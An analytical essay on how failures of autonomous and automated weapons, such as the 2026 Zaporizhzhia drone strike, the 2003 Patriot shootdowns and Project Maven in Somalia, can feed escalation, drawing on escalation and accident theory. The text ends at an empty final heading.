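# How failures of autonomous military systems can lead to political crises and escalation

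## Failures, their successive effects and the kinds of escalation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies and air-defence units have operated weapons with some of this ability for decades, mostly against incoming missiles, and Russia and Ukraine are now testing small attack drones that have it. When such a weapon fails, it may fire at an airliner, at an ally's aircraft or across a border that its owner meant to respect. The affected government then has to work out what happened and whether anyone intended it, and its response can matter more than the original damage. Research on this problem combines older work on how complex technical systems go wrong with Cold War work on how limited conflicts grow. Few public cases involve fully autonomous weapons, so most of the evidence comes from older automated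 defences, human errors, experiments and wargames.

### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

A widely used definition of autonomous weapons comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop (2023) reported that this includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they need no further input before they fire. The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text defines an operator as a person.

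The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way, as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the ICRC concludes that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This consequence is more useful for the study of crises than the definition, because a government that has to explain a strike within hours may not know what its weapon fired at, or why.

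The two definitions differ on borderline cases. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes mines, unguided munitions, cyber tools and munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. A mine seems to fit the Red Cross definition, since the person who lays it doesn't know who it will hit or when. Just Security, a law and policy journal, complained in 2026 that the term "autonomous weapons" still "has no settled meaning" and that people routinely conflate its sub-types.

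An automated weapon carries out a fixed, pre-programmed response. For example, a shipboard gun may fire at anything that approaches above a set speed on a set course. The Forge, a website of the Australian Defence Department, places automated and autonomous systems on a single spectrum, with remotely piloted drones at the automated end. That grouping obscures whether a person or the weapon chose the target, which is what people most want to know after a mistaken strike. A person at a control station always chooses a remotely piloted drone's target. An old missile defence system running simple rules may select its own targets, and so meet the American definition of autonomy however primitive its software. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 were supervised defences of this older kind.

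Much of the "AI" in the Ukraine war does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Usually an operator finds and designates a target, and software keeps the drone locked on to it for the last seconds of flight, after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. As Hindustan Times points out, such a drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that selects its own target. The two differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice, neither of which an observer on the ground can see.

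Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets but leave the formal decision to a person. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported on two Israeli examples, Lavender and The Gospel; the Israeli military rejects their account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Future systems may do more than advise. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes a future shift from systems in which a human takes the first step to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for every critical operational decision.

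### What counts as a failure

A failure here means any outcome that the system's owner did not intend, whether or not a component malfunctioned. This definition is broad but close to official usage. The Directive aims to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", and the 2012 edition's list of causes, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, includes human error, problems in human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. A broad definition also suits the study of political crises, because a government harmed by a failure sees the outcome first and learns the cause later, if at all.

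Four kinds of failure recur:

- Component malfunction: a sensor, a motor or a piece of code does not do what its designers built it to do.
- Misidentification by a system working as designed: every part performs to specification and the software still puts an object in the wrong class, usually because the object or the setting differs from anything that its rules or training data covered.
- Loss of communication or recall: the operator can no longer reach the weapon to correct it or call it off. Jamming is the commonest cause on the Ukrainian front, where many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target.
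- Breakdown between operator and machine: the machine behaves in a way that its operator misreads, trusts too far or does not notice.

The Forge takes its example of the last kind from civil aviation. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 believed the autopilot was flying the aircraft, and were so occupied with a faulty landing-gear light that they did not notice it slowly descending. The fault was trivial, but because nobody was monitoring the autopilot, the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades and 101 people died.

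Different kinds of failure leave different evidence. After a malfunction, the owner may be able to show the injured government a broken part. A misidentification leaves no such evidence because the weapon did what its software told it to do, so an accusation that someone intended the result is harder to rebut. Machine learning adds to this difficulty. The system derives its own rules from patterns in data, so even its builders cannot fully predict its behaviour and may struggle to reconstruct it afterwards.

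One incident can also belong to several kinds at once. The Directive requires that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must either break off or obtain further operator input. A weapon without a radio link can only break off. If its software misjudges the situation and does not break off, no operator can stop it. Leaving out the link is a design choice and not in itself a failure, but it removes the chance to catch a later one.

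### Orders of effect

US military targeting doctrine distinguishes direct from indirect effects. In the public editions of the joint targeting manual, a direct or "first-order" effect is the immediate result of an action, with no event in between, such as turbines stopping when a bomb hits a power station. Indirect effects, labelled second-, third- or higher-order, occur later or elsewhere through an intermediate step. For example, a hospital loses electricity, then factories close, then a government loses support. Planners use the distinction to consider what a strike will achieve beyond the immediate damage. The latest public edition dates from 2018, as NDTV notes, so it is not known outside the military whether the newest text defines these effects in the same way.

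Planners trace a chain of effects through physical systems, but a study of crises has to trace it through decisions, so the line between first- and second-order effects falls in a different place. The first-order effect of a failure is the physical result, such as deaths, a sunken ship or a burnt-out depot. Second-order effects begin when a government, a public, a military unit or another machine responds. Third-order effects are the lasting changes those responses cause in alliances, doctrine, law, weapons programmes or the balance between rivals. The hospital that loses power, an indirect effect in targeting doctrine, is therefore still a first-order effect here, because nobody has yet responded.

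The numbers count causal steps, not severity. On 10 February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israel then struck the airbase from which the drone had flown, and Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid. Israel responded by attacking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, until Russia intervened to calm the exchange. The Forge presents this as a case of machines encouraging risk. Iran sent the drone on purpose, so this was not a failure as defined above, but it shows that the size of the first effect is a poor guide to the size of the next. A failure may also kill hundreds of people and draw only a protest note. Later effects can reduce tension too. A reassuring telephone call is a second-order effect, and a hotline that two rivals set up afterwards is a third-order one.

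The order of an effect also doesn't indicate how soon it occurs. An automatic battery that returns fire produces a second-order effect within seconds, while a first-order effect may take weeks, as when someone wounded in the original strike later dies of the injury.

Causes become harder to assign with confidence further along the chain of effects. The link between an explosion and its victims is usually clear. A government's reprisal may result partly from the explosion and partly from an election, and a new weapons programme five years later will have many causes. Claims about such third-order effects therefore need more evidence.

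### Thresholds, ladders and stability

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants" (quoted in Johnson, 2021, *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*). Fighting can therefore grow bloodier for months without escalating in this sense, if neither side thinks that anything important has changed. Even a single shot can be an escalation if it crosses a threshold that one side considers significant.

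Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke, two earlier theorists, wrote of salient limits, the unspoken boundaries that opponents avoid crossing. On The Forge's reading of Smoke, both sides understand and respect such limits, which might be a river, a border, or the difference between soldiers and cities. RAND's phrase "one or more" also allows for a limit that only one government recognizes. If both sides knew every threshold, they could cross one by accident only by losing control of a weapon. Since some thresholds are known to only one side, a commander can also cross one with an order that seemed routine, and learn this only from the other side's response.

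The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published a 16-step version in 1962, which rose from "subcrisis disagreement" through a show of force, acts of violence and controlled local war to all-out war and its aftermath. His later and more famous ladder has 44 rungs. Some gaps between rungs are psychologically harder to cross than others. Kahn's successors call these gaps firebreaks, and the widest separates conventional from nuclear weapons. Kahn also recognised that a conflict can widen as well as intensify. Later writers call an increase in the intensity of violence vertical escalation and its spread to new places or participants horizontal escalation.

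Johnson stresses that states can skip rungs on the escalation ladder and come down as well as go up, and that two opponents may be on different rungs at the same moment. In any actual crisis, each government also judges for itself what the rungs are, and the danger is that one side will take what it believes to be a small step and the other will see it as a large one.

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Some writers also use the term to include the absence of an arms race. The pressure to strike first arises when a government believes that its forces, or the sensors and communications that direct them, may not survive if it waits. Johnson describes one route to that belief, the "capability/vulnerability paradox". Relying on a resource such as digital networks makes a military more effective but leaves it crippled if the resource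 is lost. Its rival therefore has a reason to attack early to exploit this weakness, and the military has a reason to attack before it loses the resource.

An event can cross a threshold without reducing stability. A border skirmish, for example, may do so while both sides' nuclear forces remain safe and their generals calm. Stability can also decline when no threshold is crossed, since a string of false alarms from a new warning system might leave its owner afraid to wait before acting.

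### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Most cases of escalation fall into three kinds. Escalation is accidental if nobody in authority ordered the act that crossed the threshold, inadvertent if someone in authority ordered it without knowing about the threshold, and deliberate if they ordered it knowing about the threshold.

A government may escalate deliberately to win, to show resolve, to test its opponent's resolve or to avoid losing. Accidental escalation includes mistakes and unauthorised acts, such as a missile that flies off course or an officer who fires without permission. Johnson adds "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party provokes two others into a confrontation, for instance by attacking one state's nuclear command network in a way that makes the victim suspect its main rival.

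Inadvertent escalation is the hardest of these to picture, because everyone involved is in control and doing what they meant to do. The fullest treatment is *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) by the American political scientist Barry Posen, which examines conventional war between nuclear powers. For example, one side might bomb radars and airfields to protect its own aircraft, but some of those radars also warn of nuclear attack and some of the airfields house nuclear bombers. The attacker regards the campaign as conventional, while the defender sees its ability to retaliate shrinking each day and begins to consider using its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

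Posen traced this outcome to three causes. The first is the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so defensive preparations look like preparations for attack. The second is the "fog of war", the confusion of combat, in which neither government knows exactly what its forces have hit or what the other side believes. The third is offensive doctrine, since armed forces that train to strike early and deep will reach sensitive targets sooner. Failures of autonomous systems contribute most directly to the second cause. When a system misidentifies a target, both sides have one more event to explain, and the attacker's own explanation may be wrong.

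Johnson warns that the categories are not mutually exclusive. He gives the example of a government that launches nuclear weapons because its warning system wrongly reports an attack. It makes sense to classify each step separately rather than give the whole sequence one label. The false alarm is a failure, and the launch is deliberate escalation in every legal and military sense, even though it is based on that error.

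The same method applies when an accident is used as a pretext. Suppose a patrol drone strays over a border and kills four soldiers, and the neighbouring government, which has wanted a certain valley for years, calls this an act of war and invades. If that government sincerely regards the deaths as a grave change, the drone's owner has escalated by accident and the neighbour has then escalated deliberately. If its leaders privately know that the deaths were an accident, and would have let them pass had they not wanted the valley, the drone crossed no threshold and the invasion is the only escalation. The two cases look identical from outside but call for different remedies. A better drone might have prevented the war in the first case. In the second, the leaders would probably have found another excuse to invade, so the drone mainly affected when the war began.

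Escalation is harder to classify when leaders authorise a deployment but nobody orders the particular shot that follows, and autonomous weapons make such cases common. Suppose a minister orders armed, self-targeting boats to patrol a strait, and one of them sinks a foreign vessel. If the boat fired outside the limits of time, area or target class that its commander had set, the sinking was accidental, much as if a sailor had fired against orders. If the vessel fell within those limits, the commander had authorised the shot in advance, and the escalation was inadvertent if he did not know that the other side would regard the sinking as a grave step. The deployment itself may also have crossed a threshold, if the neighbour regarded armed machines in the strait as intolerable from the first day.

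It is usually clear whether someone ordered a human crew to fire. But whether an autonomous weapon's shot counts as ordered depends on how precisely the commander described the permitted targets, and that description may be a set of training images. The distinction between accidental and inadvertent escalation still applies, but an investigator would have to read the weapon's software to draw it.

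### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front. One hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. The deaths attracted no special notice until 24 August, when the New York Times published Andrew Kramer's investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Kramer reported that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that its software then selected the exact object to hit, "most likely propane tanks".

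Investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group gave off no radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering, but it is little evidence of who chose the target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The drones carried the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian officials said that the computer from the attack was unencrypted. They found terrain images on it, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. They also found the only direct evidence about target selection, which was code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

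Independent confirmation does not extend to the fatal drone. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two others that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were its own. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of the investigation by an independent Russian outlet, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, though according to Kramer the forensic team did examine it. The interpretation of the code comes from officials of a country at war with the drone's owner, and nobody has published a record of what the software did in its last seconds. It seems well supported that these drones carried software able to pick out an object, but the claim that this one picked out a propane tank on this approach remains an inference from its programming, as the words "most likely" indicate.

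The claim that this was a first also needs qualifying. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Two months earlier, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) had reported a Ukrainian industry figure's account of a test two years before, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area.

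The strike seems to have gone wrong because of a fault or limit in the drone's navigation. If the account is right, the software selected the kind of target it had been trained to select. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station, and Hindustan Times identifies the wall it hit as that of an apartment block. Human pilots also fly drones into walls, but a pilot might have steered clear or broken off the attack, which nobody could do without a radio link. Autonomous flight therefore probably contributed to the deaths, though autonomous target selection may not have.

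The word "failure" only partly fits this case. The drone missed its target, and in that narrow sense the outcome was unintended. But local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. A drone that hit a propane tank at a working petrol station could easily have killed people too, and nothing in the public record shows that Russia wanted to spare the people nearby.

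The three deaths are the first-order effect. The reported second-order effects are modest: a forensic inquiry, alarmed statements from Ukrainian officers and experts, and press coverage seven weeks later. The talks on autonomous weapons planned for Geneva in November 2026 do not count as an effect of the strike, because governments have held such talks there for 12 years.

In escalation theory, a threshold depends on what the participants think has changed. Hindustan Times describes the technology under the heading "The line the drone crossed", and there may well have been such a line in engineering terms, but it is hard to find a participant who thought that anything had changed. Russian airstrikes had already killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians. The target was of a kind that Russia was already attacking, in a city that it was already bombing. According to its former defence minister,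 Ukraine was running its own trials of self-targeting systems in Crimea, so it had little reason to declare the method itself intolerable.

When a weapon strikes a country that is at peace with the weapon's owner, the government of that country has to decide whether it is under attack. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so learning that a particular drone had hit the wrong wall would not have changed its view of Russian intentions. An error in wartime can still escalate the conflict if the weapon hits somewhere both sides have so far avoided hitting, such as a nuclear power station or the territory of a third state. If a drone with the same fault had crossed a NATO border a few hundred kilometres further west, the government there would have had to decide whether Russia was attacking it.

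## How autonomous systems come to strike the wrong target

A single error seems to have sent the Zaporizhzhia drone, a simple machine, into a wall. Larger weapons consist of radars, computers, radio links and crews that depend on one another. When such a weapon strikes the wrong target, investigators often find several minor faults that caused harm only in combination. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent such accidents.

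### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are to be expected in systems that combine two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. The book grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expected that small failures there would occasionally combine faster than anyone could understand them.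 He called the result a normal accident because it follows from the way the system is built, even though it may be rare.

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed. The operators thought it was shut, concluded that the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling it needed. Perrow considered extra alarms and backups an uncertain remedy because each one adds parts that can interact. He also doubted that reorganisation would help, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise on the spot, while tight coupling requires drilled obedience to a central plan, and he did not think one organisation could supply both.

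In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run complex and tightly coupled operations with remarkably few disasters. They credited leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training and a willingness to let whoever sees a problem take charge. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who notices a hazard can stop a landing. This work became known as high-reliability theory.

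Carrier crews launch and recover aircraft many times a day, so they soon see the results of their mistakes. A missile crew may serve for years without firing in combat, which gives it much less to learn from. The Berkeley group's findings may therefore not apply to weapons.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested both theories against the record of the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The record seemed to favour the optimists, because the United States had kept thousands of weapons ready for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan searched the archives for near misses and found many. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm that spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin,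 faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and the pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors, believing war had begun, prepared to take off until someone in a car signalled them to stop.

As a safety measure, the US Air Force kept a B-52 in the air near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the radar station and caused a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, which is what they expected to see in a Soviet attack.

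Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. He put more weight on organisational politics than Perrow had, arguing that commands with reputations to protect learned little because they tended to blame individuals or treat a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that any organisation was immune to accidents. It also counts in the optimists' favour that none of Sagan's near misses ended in nuclear war. The dispute is hard to settle because neither theory predicts how often accidents will happen. Engineers can learn from Perrow where to expect trouble, but a long run without disaster is compatible with both views.

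### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, Patriot, shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April. Three airmen died. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's task in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

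Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems as an Army engineering psychologist. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and Hawley found its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they were unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. By Hawley's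 account, the Army came out of the war trusting automatic mode far too much, and he argued for caution in 1992 without success.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to their base in Kuwait in the early hours. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile based on its flight profile and the lack of a reply identifying it as friendly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the criteria reflected anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The inquiry board thought the Army should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

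Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery's equipment.

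The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. The board described the crew as operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from headquarters, not that the machine was choosing targets alone. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

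The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had barely prepared them for false alarms. They followed their rules of engagement and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. In the British account, however, the crew launched this missile, so it is unclear how much the mode mattered in this shootdown.

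The US and British findings differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and a return route that planners had drawn without considering where the Patriot batteries were. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

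After losing the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check before anything fired. The software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and it destroyed the F-18. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know the system was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

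The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls: Mode 4 had performed very poorly, air-defence units did not share what they saw, and Patriot's largely automatic way of working suited a heavy missile attack rather than the war that took place. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It shot down two friendly aircraft, an apparently low rate of one per 20,500 sorties, but those two were among only eleven targets it engaged, counting just the missiles and the two aircraft. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles, the same two errors would have amounted to about one engagement in 450. To match that proportion with only nine missiles, it would have needed an error rate of about one in two million sorties. A weapon can therefore become much less trustworthy when real targets become scarce, even if its software does not change.

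Perrow's theory fits how a dead transponder, missing codes, delayed equipment and an over-broad definition combined within a minute. It fits the F-18 case even better, because the standby order was a safety measure that created a new way for an accident to happen. But people had foreseen several of the individual faults. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises and remained "puzzled" that the problem had never received a robust fix, and Hawley had urged caution 11 years earlier about automatic mode. A high-reliability theorist could read the same record as a list of repairs the Army had failed to make. Sagan's account of organisations that draw the wrong lesson from success seems to explain that neglect best.

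### Damage potential and shared software

The harm a failing weapon causes depends largely on how long the failure continues. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines damage potential as the amount of damage a failing system could do before a human operator can correct it. It depends on the hazard of the task, the setting and the type of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval after each task, so its operator can halt it after one bad engagement. A supervised weapon continues until someone notices the problem, understands it and intervenes. Nobody can intervene in time with a fully autonomous weapon, and in the extreme case it keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

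A simple product gives a rough measure:

wrong engagements = systems sharing the flaw × engagements per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone intervenes

The figures below are invented. They compare one supervised air-defence battery with 200 attack drones that have no radio link and run the same target-recognition software.

| | One supervised battery | 200 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Systems sharing the flaw | 1 | 200 |
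| Engagements per hour, each | 10 | 0.5 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Hours until someone intervenes | 0.2 | 2 |
| Expected wrong engagements | 0.2 | 20 |

The expected number of wrong engagements is a hundred times higher for the drone fleet than for the battery, even though the software is equally inaccurate in both cases and each drone fires far less often than the battery. The battery's crew stop it after 12 minutes, perhaps before it has hit a wrong target. The drones' owner learns of the problem only after two hours. By then each drone has made one attack on average, and if each carries a single warhead, the fleet has used up its weapons.

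The same average of 20 wrong attacks per mission can come from very different distributions of errors. If the 200 drones err independently, for instance because of random noise in each camera, the number of wrong attacks will nearly always lie between about 12 and 28. But suppose the errors come from the software, which mistakes a certain kind of civilian lorry for a rocket launcher, and that these lorries fill the target area on one mission in ten. The average is still 20, but the owner may see nine missions without an error before one in which all 200 drones attack civilian lorries.

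Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between one drone's error and another's. For *n* drones that each err with probability *p*, the variance in the number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. With 200 drones and a 10 per cent error rate, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 4 if the errors are independent, about 19 if their correlation is 0.1, and 60 if they are perfectly correlated. Scharre therefore warns that large numbers of a military's autonomous weapons of the same type could fail simultaneously.

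Identical software given the same input will normally produce the same classification, so one weapon's error can recur in every other weapon that runs it. Human errors can be correlated too, as every Patriot crew in Iraq had learned to trust the system. But soldiers differ in experience, eyesight and temperament, and one crew's mistake seldom recurs in 200 others within the hour. Engineers can correct a flaw in shared software everywhere at once, but only after somebody has recognised the failure and only in weapons that can still receive the correction.

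### Whether a human supervisor catches the error

Scharre treats the person who approves each engagement as a natural fail-safe. The Tornado case suggests that this safeguard is weaker than it looks, since a crew trained to trust the system and given a minute to decide may approve whatever the screen shows. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

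Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both in an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They played five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured.

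In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The other rounds had no adviser and served as a control. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its advice was correct. Their main hypothesis, registered in advance, was that people who know a little about AI would rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognize its limits.

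Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with an adviser. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong switched in response to AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. People followed the human analyst more than the algorithm when both had completed their training, but followed the algorithm more when both were still in training.

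These results support the idea that reliance on AI rises and then falls with experience, but the differences are only a few percentage points. The outcome also mixes bias with good use of the advice, which was correct in half of the scenarios where it was given, so a switch could replace a wrong answer with a right one. Among participants with low confidence in their own ability, the score for using the advice accurately rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. The 23 per cent understates how often people gave way when they disagreed with the adviser, because those who already agreed had no reason to switch.

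Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public can reasonably represent junior military personnel in a task this simple, though they also recommend studying people who do such work. A Patriot crew would probably rely on the machine more than the participants did, because crew members see its classification before forming their own view and believe a missile may kill them if they hesitate. Training could increase or reduce that reliance, depending on what it teaches. In the experiment, participants with extensive knowledge of AI switched their answers less often, while the Army's training had encouraged Patriot crews to trust the system.

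### Early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia

Evidence from real operations is scarcer. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began with software for finding people and vehicles in drone footage, reached American special forces in Somalia in December 2017. It is a decision-support system, so a person still orders each strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before its arrival with the two years after, using the records of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from military action. The Intercept co-published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

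Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news summary of the study, reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes before December 2017 and 153 afterwards. The minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes in which Airwars recorded civilians killed or injured rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike. Chance alone could explain the shift from one in seven to one in five because the samples are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine incidents.

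The rules also changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The White House would neither confirm nor deny this. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Maven arrived in December, so the "before" period includes nine months of the looser rules, and the comparison can't separate their effect from Maven's. A month-by-month count might help, because Maven could not have caused an increase that began in the spring of 2017.

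No one outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. Shabibi acknowledges that without this information, it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Airwars' counts also depend on identifying who carried out each strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* argues that some of Airwars' 2024 entries attribute other forces' operations to the United States. That criticism concerns a later period, but it shows how misattributed strikes can enter the data.

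The study's data support Shabibi's finding that there is no evidence AI made strikes more accurate or reduced harm, but they do not show that AI increased the harm. Maven may have done so by letting the military find more targets faster, which was one of its aims. That would have raised engagements per hour, the second term in the product above, and killed more civilians even if the error rate stayed the same. The early software's detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, but those figures do not refer to Somalia, where the footage used for its first training came from.

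A correct detection can still contribute to an attack on civilians. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha, Syria, in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but its occupants were wrongly judged to be enemies.

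### Human error and the comparison that is missing

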